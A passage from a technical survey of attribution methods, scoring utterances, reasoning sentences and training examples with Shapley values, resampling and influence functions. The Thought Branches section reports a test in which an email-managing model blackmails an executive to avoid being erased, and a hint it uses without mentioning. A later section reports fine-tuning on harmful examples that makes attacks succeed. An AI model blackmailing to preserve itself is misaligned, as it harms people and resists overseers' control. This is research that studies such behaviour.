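### Scoring single utterances

Between a whole speaker and a whole class of speeches lies the single remark. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, score each utterance in conversations where one model tries to reach a goal, such as selling furniture or settling a dispute. The method has four steps:

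1. Choose a subset of the model's utterances.
2. Rebuild the conversation from those utterances and the partner's replies to them.
3. Let two models continue the conversation to its end, usually twice, and average the scores that an evaluator gives the outcomes.
4. Repeat this for up to 200 subsets, and fit KernelSHAP to estimate each utterance's Shapley value.

In their worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game and Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia says she needs to win, offers to help afterwards, makes a more specific offer (five more minutes, then a detailed outline), and closes the deal. The value is 5.0 with none of her utterances, 8.0 with all four, 7.5 with only the specific offer, and 6.8 with only the other three. The estimated Shapley values of the four utterances, in order, are 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the gain of 3.0.

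SAVOIR then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 10, so Mia's closing remark gets 0 even though its estimated effect was positive. The rescaled scores can rank utterances within a conversation, but a 0 doesn't mean that a remark was useless.

Continuing the conversation corrects much of the distortion caused by deleting a remark, because the speakers can make up for what is missing. The rebuilt part of the conversation remains distorted, since Benjamin's reply to the second offer stays the same even in versions where he never heard the first. The scores also measure what an utterance makes possible in future conversations, which may differ from its effect on the actual outcome.

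Feng and colleagues built the scores to train better negotiators, and they tested them mainly by how well the trained models negotiated. On 14 difficult scenarios, a model trained on a language model's estimates of credit scored 6.68 out of 10 for reaching its goals, and one trained on SAVOIR's scores reached 7.18. Using only the simulated futures gave 6.89, and using only the Shapley step gave 6.96. However, scores can be useful for training without being accurate explanations.

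### Steps in a chain of reasoning

The simplest way to score a reasoning step is to interrupt the model just before and just after it, make it answer each time, and compare the answers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) shows why this misleads. If a model always does a decisive calculation near the end of its reasoning, its forced answers will be poor until then. The calculation therefore gets all the credit, even if an earlier sentence had already committed the model to doing it.

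Their alternative is to let the model finish. For a sentence S, they keep the reasoning up to and including S and generate 100 continuations, each ending in an answer. They also go back to just before S and generate 100 continuations in which the model writes a new sentence T in its place. Sometimes T only rephrases S, so they compare the two sentences' meanings with software and keep the runs in which they differ. The importance of S is the distance between the two sets of answers:

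importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(x) × ln[ q(x) / p(x) ]

Suppose the model recommends closing the bridge in 90% of runs that keep the sentence "I should check the closure rule", and in 60% of runs that replace it with something else. The importance is

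0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.23, so their order matters. The divergence is also never negative, so 0.31 could mean that the sentence made closure either more or less likely. For a yes-or-no verdict, the difference of 30 percentage points is easier to read, but the divergence is more useful when there are many possible answers.

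Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains of reasoning about ten difficult mathematics problems, using a 14-billion-parameter model. Sentences that set a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked influenced the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Measuring influence with forced answers instead made calculations appear the most influential.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. The chance of a correct answer fell over several sentences, then jumped at the thirteenth, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. That leads to the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer at that point didn't reveal the jump, because it hadn't yet done the conversion.

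Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through everything the model writes afterwards. To isolate direct links between sentences, the researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results of the two methods correlated only weakly, with an average of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different effects. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

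### When a deleted idea comes back

Checking that T differs from S doesn't stop the model from returning to the idea later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resample repeatedly. Whenever the idea returns, they go back to that point and generate the text again, until it stays away. The number of attempts is the sentence's resilience. They then measure importance using only runs in which nothing like S appears from its original position onwards:

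importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | idea absent throughout) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

This can change the result a great deal. In the bridge case, suppose the model returns to the closure rule in three-quarters of the runs behind the 60% figure, and recommends closure in 70% of those runs but in only 30% of the runs that never return to the rule. Comparing 30% with the original 90% gives an importance of 1.03 nats instead of 0.31.

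They used the method on a test in which a model managing company email learns that an executive is about to erase it and is having an affair. In some runs the model threatens to reveal the affair. Its reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like a motive. Across four models, such sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and keeping them out changed the outcome by only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email the executive about the affair, had a much larger effect. The original importance measure had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

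Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival rationalise the decision more than they drive it. They call this a null finding, and note that a motive could operate inside the model without appearing in its text. Part of the planning sentences' importance follows almost by definition, because a chain of reasoning that never mentions using the affair is unlikely to end in blackmail.

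The same study gives a reason to let the model write the replacement text. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences often fitted badly, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them. An analyst who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't matter.

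Some influences are spread across many sentences of a model's reasoning, so they are hard to detect in any one of them. In another experiment, a prompt contained a hint toward a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. Macar and colleagues copied the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often. Scoring one step at a time would give each of these choices a small score and could miss their combined effect.

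The computation required limits all of these methods. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, needs about 14,400 continuations. Using fewer continuations per chain gives less detail about each chain but makes it practical to look for patterns across many. To study how a model screened job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of an application, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that pushed the model towards rejection. "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

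## Valuing training data by retraining on subsets

The direct way to measure what a training example contributed is to train new models with and without it. Suppose the city engineer has 1,000 photographs of cracks, each labelled "dangerous" or "harmless", and trains a small model to classify new ones. The engineer wants to know how much each photograph added to the model's accuracy.

### Data Shapley

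In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to this problem and called the result Data Shapley. The players are the training examples, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the subset S, measured on separate test examples. An example's value therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data.

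Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values with truncated Monte Carlo, a version of permutation sampling that stops early in each order:

1. Train a model on all the examples and record its performance.
2. Put the examples in a random order.
3. Add them one at a time, train a new model after each addition, and credit the new example with the change in performance.
4. When performance comes within a chosen tolerance of the full model's, stop training and give the remaining examples in that order zero.
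5. Repeat with new orders until the average credits settle.

With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 orders, the method requires up to a million training runs without truncation. If accuracy usually levels off after 100 photographs, truncation leaves about 100,000 runs, which would take nearly 12 days at ten seconds each. Truncation also leaves a harmful photograph unpenalized in the orders where it comes after the cutoff.

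Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabeled some examples in three datasets, then inspected the examples from lowest value to highest. They found the errors sooner when they ranked examples by Data Shapley than by leave-one-out scores. For two of the three models, using leave-one-out scores was about as slow as inspecting examples at random.

Ghorbani and Zou also valued whole sources. They trained a model to predict colon cancer using medical records from 22 British health centres, and the Nottingham centre's data got a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor across the whole population, but the Nottingham patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than the others. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this difference explains the negative value.

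### When training noise hides an example's value

Training starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random batches, so two models trained on the same data differ slightly. Wang and Jia valued 20 small photographs five times, changing only the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, where 0 means no relation. Five of the photographs had wrong labels, and the values didn't reliably separate them from the rest.

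Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across random seeds, and adding one photograph to the training data changes average accuracy by 0.01 points. Detecting that change with the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power would take about 39,200 training runs with the photograph and as many without it.

Kwon and Zou (2022) found in *Beta Shapley* that an example's effect is harder to detect in larger subsets, because each new example adds less while the noise in its estimated effect tends to increase. In a test with 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, the effects of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples were indistinguishable in subsets of more than about 150. Data Shapley gives every subset size equal weight, including the sizes that provide almost no information.

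The alternatives change those weights. One description covers them all: include each of the other examples with probability t, and measure what the example in question adds on average. The rules differ only in how they choose t. With 1,000 examples, the weights work out as follows:

| Rule | Choice of t | Weight on subsets with fewer than 100 other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Always 1 | 0 |
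| Data Shapley | Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 10% |
| Data Banzhaf | Always 1/2 | Practically 0 |
| Beta Shapley, with α = 4 and β = 1 | Usually small, 1/5 on average | About 34% |

Beta Shapley draws t from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to t^(β−1) × (1 − t)^(α−1). Setting α and β to 1 gives Data Shapley. Raising α gives small subsets more weight, and raising β moves the result towards leave-one-out.

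Data Banzhaf, Wang and Jia's method, instead gives equal weight to an enormous number of subsets, so measurement errors tend to cancel. Data Shapley gives a thousandth of the total weight to the single empty subset, so an error in that one measurement directly affects the score. The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate, because the analyst can train on random halves of the data and reuse every run for every example, as with coin-toss ablations of a prompt.

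These two remedies conflict, since Data Banzhaf gives almost no weight to the small subsets where Kwon and Zou found the clearest signal. Each method beat Data Shapley at finding mislabelled examples in its inventors' tests. Wang and Jia proved that the Banzhaf value resists noise best, but their proof covers only the worst possible noise, and only pairs of examples in which one adds more than the other, on average, at every subset size.

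### Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

A k-nearest-neighbour model classifies a new photograph by a vote among the k most similar training photographs. It needs no training, and distant photographs rarely matter, which makes exact values possible. Ruoxi Jia and colleagues published an algorithm for Shapley values in 2019. It sorts the n training photographs by distance from the test photograph and works inwards from the farthest:

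score(n) = c(n) / n

score(i) = score(i + 1) + [c(i) − c(i + 1)] / k × min(k, i) / i

Here c(i) is 1 if photograph i has the correct label for the test photograph and 0 if not, and the value of a subset is the number of correct labels among the k members nearest the test photograph, divided by k. Suppose k is 1, the test photograph shows a dangerous crack, and the three training photographs, from nearest to farthest, have the labels "dangerous", "harmless" and "dangerous". The farthest scores 1/3, the middle one 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The farthest photograph has a positive score even though it doesn't affect the full model's prediction, because a model trained on it alone would give the right answer.

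In this way, irrelevant data can reduce the credit that other data receives. If all 1,000 photographs had the correct label, each would score 1/1,000, however distant it was. Adding another 1,000 irrelevant photographs with that label would halve each original photograph's score.

*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives exact algorithms for Banzhaf values that count the subsets in which adding a photograph would reverse the vote, without listing them. The algorithms use dynamic programming, which builds the counts up from smaller cases, and keep track of the number of photographs included, the running vote and the farthest photograph that still votes. When every vote counts equally, the running time grows in proportion to n × k², where n is the number of training photographs. With 1,000 training photographs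 and k = 5, that is on the order of 25,000 steps per test photograph, instead of a check of 2^1000 subsets. If closer photographs get heavier votes, the time grows in proportion to W × k × n², where W is the largest possible total weight of k votes.

In an example with k = 5, Zhang and colleagues added randomly labelled points far from the test points. The original points' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%, while their Banzhaf values didn't change and the added points all had Banzhaf values of zero. That makes the Banzhaf value attractive for data markets where sellers might pad their submissions. But it also assigns almost no value to useful examples that have many substitutes. Among 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, even the one nearest the test point would have a Banzhaf value of practically zero.

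Values computed exactly for a nearest-neighbour model may not apply to a language model trained on the same data, because the language model may use the data differently. To approximate the language model more closely, Schoch, Mishra and Ji (2023), in *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values*, valued examples with a simple linear classifier that takes the language model's own internal representations as input. They dropped the lowest-valued examples and trained the language model on the rest. On a small test of logical inference, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.1% for one model and from 61.8% to 65.2% for another. On two larger datasets, the gains were at most 0.7 percentage points. When they used the second model's representations to choose the first model's training data for the logical inference test, the first model's accuracy fell to 76.2%,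 lower than with no filtering.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is infeasible. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides the alternatives into faster approximations and surrogates that need no training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to approximate data values while the model trains.

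In each of training's many small steps, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which shows how the model's loss (its error) on that example would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the batch's total loss. In-Run Data Shapley treats every step as a separate game among the examples in the batch. A subset's value is how much the step would have reduced the loss on a chosen validation text if it had used only that subset.

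Because each step is small, a Taylor expansion approximates this reduction well. To first order, example z gets

credit(z) = η × g(val) · g(z)

where η is the step size, g(val) and g(z) are the gradients for the validation text and the example, and the dot is a dot product. An example earns credit when its gradient points the same way as the validation text's. These effects simply add up, so each example's Shapley value is its own term. The second-order version adds a correction:

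−(η² / 2) × g(z)ᵀ H Σ g(j)

The Hessian H describes how the validation gradient changes as the parameters move, and the sum is over the batch. The correction can reduce the credit given to near-duplicates, which move the parameters in the same direction.

For a model with one parameter, a step size of 0.1, a validation gradient of 2 and H = 1, two examples with gradients of 3 and −1 get first-order credits of 0.6 and −0.2. The correction changes these to 0.57 and −0.19, which add up to 0.38, the exact fall in loss if the loss curve is a parabola. By the additivity axiom, an example's credits over all steps add up to its Shapley value for the whole run.

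Computing a separate gradient for each example would be slow, but for a typical layer the dot product of two gradients equals the product of two much smaller dot products, which can be computed from numbers that ordinary training already produces. The first-order version therefore takes hardly longer than normal training, and the second-order version takes about twice as long.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues used the method while training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on part of the Pile, a public collection of text that its creators had already filtered. About 16% of the passages had negative values. Some of these merely differed from the validation text, but many were clearly low quality. A new model trained without the negative-value passages reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The values also changed during training. For a mathematical validation text, general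 web pages helped in the first few steps, then briefly hurt, and finally made almost no difference.

The retraining version of Data Shapley measures how much an example adds, on average, to models trained on different subsets. In-Run Data Shapley measures how much the example helped one particular model during its actual training run. If an early passage teaches the model grammar that later makes physics papers easier to learn, the in-run score counts only the immediate fall in loss. It leaves out how removing the passage would change every later training step. The score can show what drove progress during a finished run, but it doesn't predict the effect of retraining without the passage. The analyst also has to choose the validation text before training starts, or save copies of the model during training.

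The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's movement using past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to Adam and keeps 95% of normal training speed on GPT-2. Within one run, its scores correlated above 0.99 with the measured effects of single steps, compared with 0.84 for the original formula.

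They also report a correlation of only 0.06 between retraining-based values under the two procedures, and conclude that an example's value depends on the procedure. The 0.84 is better evidence for this than the 0.06. Noise alone might explain the 0.06, since Wang and Jia found an even lower rank correlation when they changed only the seed.

### Do data values help in choosing training data?

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing the examples with the highest values produces better training data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that, without further assumptions, Shapley values can be no better than random guessing at predicting which of two datasets would train the better model.

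Their example has three data owners and a test that draws equally on three topics. If each owner covers a different topic, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and any two owners together score 2/3. If instead owners 1 and 2 hold the same data on two topics and owner 3 covers the third, all three values are still 1/3, but owners 1 and 2 together score 2/3, while owners 1 and 3 score 1. A buyer who can afford only two datasets can't tell from the values which pair to choose.

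Shapley values are much better for selecting training data when some of the data is bad. Wang, Yang and colleagues proved that if every clean example is at least as useful as every bad one, whatever other examples are in the training set, then the examples with the highest Shapley values are exactly the clean ones. In experiments with correct labels, selection by Shapley value did at best slightly better than an average random choice. With many labels flipped, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

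*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures to diminishing returns. A ranking gives each example a fixed value, but each example selected changes how much the next one adds. A fixed ranking therefore becomes less reliable as the examples overlap more.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley values but use them differently. Their method, NASH, computes an example's value separately for each validation item, which takes no extra training runs because the usual score is just the average of these values. It then picks examples one at a time to maximise

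Σ −exp(−λ × total value of the chosen examples for item v)

with the sum running over validation items v. The constant λ sets how quickly further help for the same item loses its worth. In the case of the overlapping owners, owners 1 and 2 are worth 1/2 each on both of their topics, and owner 3 is worth 1 on the third. Once the method has chosen owner 1, it prefers owner 3 to owner 2 for any positive λ.

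In the main experiments, which used models as large as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, NASH beat both random choice and ordinary Shapley rankings at every selection size, although for language models it used a fast substitute for retraining. This revises the pessimistic reading of the 2024 result. The values contain useful information about what to select, but averaging them into one score per example discards much of it.

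Single scores help somewhat with the more modest task of removing the worst examples. Ding and colleagues took a small language model's training set of 5,000 film-review sentences and dropped the 10% with the lowest Adam-based values. Accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after dropping a random 10%. When they dropped 20%, the advantage shrank to 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 test sentences.

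## Predicting the effect of training data without retraining

Where retraining is too expensive, influence functions replace it with a prediction, which uses slopes computed from a single training run.

### The first-order prediction

Suppose each training example has a weight that multiplies its loss during training. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and a weight of 0 removes the example. Let f(w) be some measurement of the model that results from the weights w, such as its loss on one test photograph. Finding f(w) exactly for new weights means training again, but if f changes smoothly, its slopes at the original weights give an estimate:

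f(w) ≈ f(1) + β · (w − 1)

The 1 stands for a list of ones, and β(i) is the rate at which the measurement changes as example i's weight rises. These slopes are the influence function. Removing an example changes its weight by −1, so the predicted measurement changes by −β(i). If three photographs have β values of 0.02, −0.005 and 0.01, removing all three should change the test loss by

−(0.02 − 0.005 + 0.01) = −0.025

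The loss falls, so the three photographs together made the model slightly worse at this test, although the second one helped.

Once the analyst has β, they can predict the effect of removing any set of examples by addition alone. But this assumes that the slope measured for tiny changes in weight holds all the way to complete removal, and that the effects of several examples add up.

### The classical formula

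Frank Hampel introduced influence functions into statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The classical version assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss, where the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Giving one example slightly more weight upsets this balance, and the parameters move until it returns. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, write the effect on the test loss as

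influence(i) = −g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i)

where g(test) and g(i) are the gradients of the loss on the test item and on example i, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The inverse Hessian converts a pull on the parameters into a movement. Where the loss curves steeply, the same pull moves them less.

For a model with one parameter, a test gradient of 3, an example gradient of 2 and a curvature of 4, the influence is −3 × 2 / 4 = −1.5. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one subtracts a thousandth of its loss from the average training loss, so the test loss should rise by 0.0015.

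A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. The inverse may not exist, because developers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such fixes move the result away from the true effect of removing an example.

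Several approximations make the Hessian manageable. The crudest one ignores the Hessian and compares gradients directly. K-FAC approximates it with much smaller matrices, one pair for each layer, and EK-FAC adds a correction. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The same year, Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced TRAK, which shrinks the gradients by random projection and averages the results over several models.

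The training gradients don't depend on the analyst's question, so a stored copy can be reused for many questions. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) aims to reduce the storage needed. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient-based methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. Model size alone therefore no longer rules out computing the scores, but it is harder to establish whether they predict the effect of retraining.

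### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the inverse Hessian by differentiating through the training run itself. They fix the random seed and the order of the data, so that the same weights always produce the same model. Their method then works backwards through training:

1. Start with the finished model and calculate how the measurement would change if each parameter changed slightly.
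2. Go back one step and calculate how the weights of the examples in that step's batch affected the measurement.
3. Convert the sensitivities from step 1 into sensitivities to the parameters as they were before that step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

The result is the exact β for that training run. In-Run Data Shapley counts only the immediate change in loss from an example, whereas MAGIC also tracks how the example's effect carries through every later step. Suppose an example moves a parameter slightly, the curvature is 2 and the step size is 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so about 11% of it remains after ten steps.

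Storing the model after every step would take too much space. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots, explains that this can be avoided by saving a few checkpoints and rerunning the steps between them when needed.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. For an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas TRAK's and EK-FAC's scores were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because the slope applies only to training sets close to the original.

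Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, reimplemented four methods and tested them on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training, each treated as uniform | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model and an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
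| TrackStar | The finished model, compressed gradients and a rougher Hessian | 0.18 |

MAGIC can also score individual tokens instead of whole documents. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned partly on biosecurity text, retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the slopes only slightly. If doubling a small change in weight does not even roughly double its effect, no simple formula can predict the effect of removing the example. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data used in those steps gets no score. The analyst also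 needs the model's intermediate states from training. Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final version, so outsiders can use MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning of these models.

### One model or the average model

Because training is random, the analyst has to decide whether the scores should predict the behaviour of one particular model or the average over many training runs. Single-model attribution estimates how a particular model would have turned out with different data and the same random choices, which is what an auditor needs when investigating an answer from a deployed model. Average-model attribution estimates how the results would change on average over many random seeds, which is what a developer needs when choosing data for the next model.

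MAGIC's tests measured single-model accuracy, whereas TRAK is designed to average over several models, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods. Ilyas and Engstrom note that an analyst can turn accurate single-model scores into average-model scores by repeating the calculation with different seeds and averaging the results. An analyst cannot recover the scores for a particular run from an accurate average.

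The average prediction also doesn't show how much an example affects variation between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole range of outcomes across runs with and without an example. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Ordinary influence scores would rate the second point as fairly unimportant, but a developer who wants repeatable results would have good reason to keep it.

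### Reducing the cost for many questions

Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the original training, and each further output needs another pass. TRAK and EK-FAC are slower than MAGIC for a single output in Ilyas and Engstrom's image test, but the computation they need hardly grows with the number of outputs.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes by mixing outputs. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from the sum of two outputs' gradients gives the sum of their scores. A second calculation, run forwards through training, then measures how strongly each output's scores line up with the mixture's. By repeating this with well-chosen mixtures, the method can estimate the scores of all the outputs.

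They developed two rules for choosing the mixtures. MAGE tries to recover the scores themselves, so an output whose scores are ten times larger counts a hundred times as much. SPELL gives every output equal importance, which suits predicting the effect of removals. With 500 outputs and a random 1% of the data removed, SPELL's rank correlations with retraining were:

| Passes | Image classifier | Small language model |
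|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (ordinary MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the passes therefore gives about half of the correlation. That is better than calculating the first 100 outputs exactly and estimating the rest from them, which gave correlations of 0.34 and 0.41. But the loss is still large, and an auditor with only a few outputs to explain would do better to calculate exact scores.

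### Long runs and different training recipes

MAGIC's original tests used an image classifier and fine-tuning runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch in *MathaMAGICal*. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was worked examples, simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal explanations and code. The models practised multiplying and then adding, and were tested on adding and then multiplying.

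For a model with 86 million parameters, nearly 45% of the scores were not finite numbers because the sensitivities grew by 0.4–0.5% with each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers much above 10³⁸. Limiting the sensitivities during the backward pass made every score finite, but the correlations with retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, which could be due to chance.

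Short stretches of training worked far better. Lee and colleagues trained a 152-million-parameter model for 100 more steps from each of four stages of learning, scored only the data from those steps, and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, a stretch of 400 steps gave a correlation of −0.08, but the batches were also smaller, so the length may not be the only reason. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also differentiates through segments of training instead of the whole run, to choose data for larger models.

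Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer and scored the same blocks of text again, the two rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09. Patterns among types of data did carry over between runs. Worked examples and simple facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%. An auditor could therefore reasonably report that a model's arithmetic is especially sensitive to worked examples, but could infer little about other runs from identifying one block as the source of the skill.

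### The dispute over language models

Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings. In their clearest test, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 ordinary ones. Attacks on one of them, Llama 2, succeeded 0.24% of the time before fine-tuning and 90% of the time afterwards. After fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone, the rate was only 0.48%, so the harmful examples caused the increase.

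Three gradient-based methods ranked the training examples by their influence on Llama 2's harmful answers. They put a harmful example first in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with 8% expected from random choice. For the other model, Mistral, they did so in 10–21% of cases. Comparing each model's internal representations of the texts put a harmful example first at least 96% of the time.

This is strong evidence against using those methods to find harmful data, but weaker evidence that they misjudge the effect of removing an example, because Li and colleagues didn't retrain without individual examples. If the model learns much the same thing from each of the 20 harmful examples, removing any one of them might change almost nothing, and a low score for each would be correct. The similarity method's weakness is instead that it can misjudge the effect of removal, because a text can resemble an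 answer without having contributed to it.

Sindlinger and colleagues published a more controlled evaluation in November 2026. They trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun. They selected test items that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions found the removed sentences among five million others.

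On average they did, but unevenly. Constructions such as "there are few cars" made up as much as 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences, while reflexives made up at most 30%, even though a plain keyword search found them perfectly. For factual questions, the share was at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, and direct comparison of gradients was the weakest.

Many apparent misses could still have taught the model something. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Other results looked more like errors. About a fifth of the top results for factual questions were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to a scaling step that gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

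A month earlier, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had tested such indirect evidence by retraining, in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five small models. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. For every phenomenon and in every model, this reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon hardly affected the others, so the method hadn't merely picked sentences that were useful for everything.

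This changes how to read the other two studies, because a method can fail to retrieve examples with the expected label and still find data that matters. But Dai and colleagues showed only that a very large group selected by ranking matters more than a random group. They didn't show that the first sentence in the ranking matters more than the thousandth, and Sindlinger and colleagues' uneven results give reason to doubt it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

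Critics of influence functions often combine three complaints that need different remedies: the approximations are poor, training is random, and similar examples can replace one another.

### Poor approximation

Li and colleagues attribute the inaccurate predictions to errors in estimating the inverse Hessian and to uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. MAGIC's results suggest that approximation causes much of the inaccuracy in fine-tuning. On the same GPT-2 task, computing the derivative exactly raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.26 to 0.98.

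Mlodozeniec and colleagues also weakened the objection that influence functions make sense only if the loss has a single minimum. They proved that differentiating through training converges to the classical formula at any local minimum, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof requires, among other conditions, that training continue long enough with shrinking steps. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training. Developers rarely train language models to that point, so the convergence problem remains.

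Methods that follow the training run also have errors. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left an example out of one training step, reran the remaining steps, and compared the result with the prediction. The largest correctable error came from using formulas for plain gradient descent on models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Matching the formula to the optimizer raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at the lowest learning rate tested for each.

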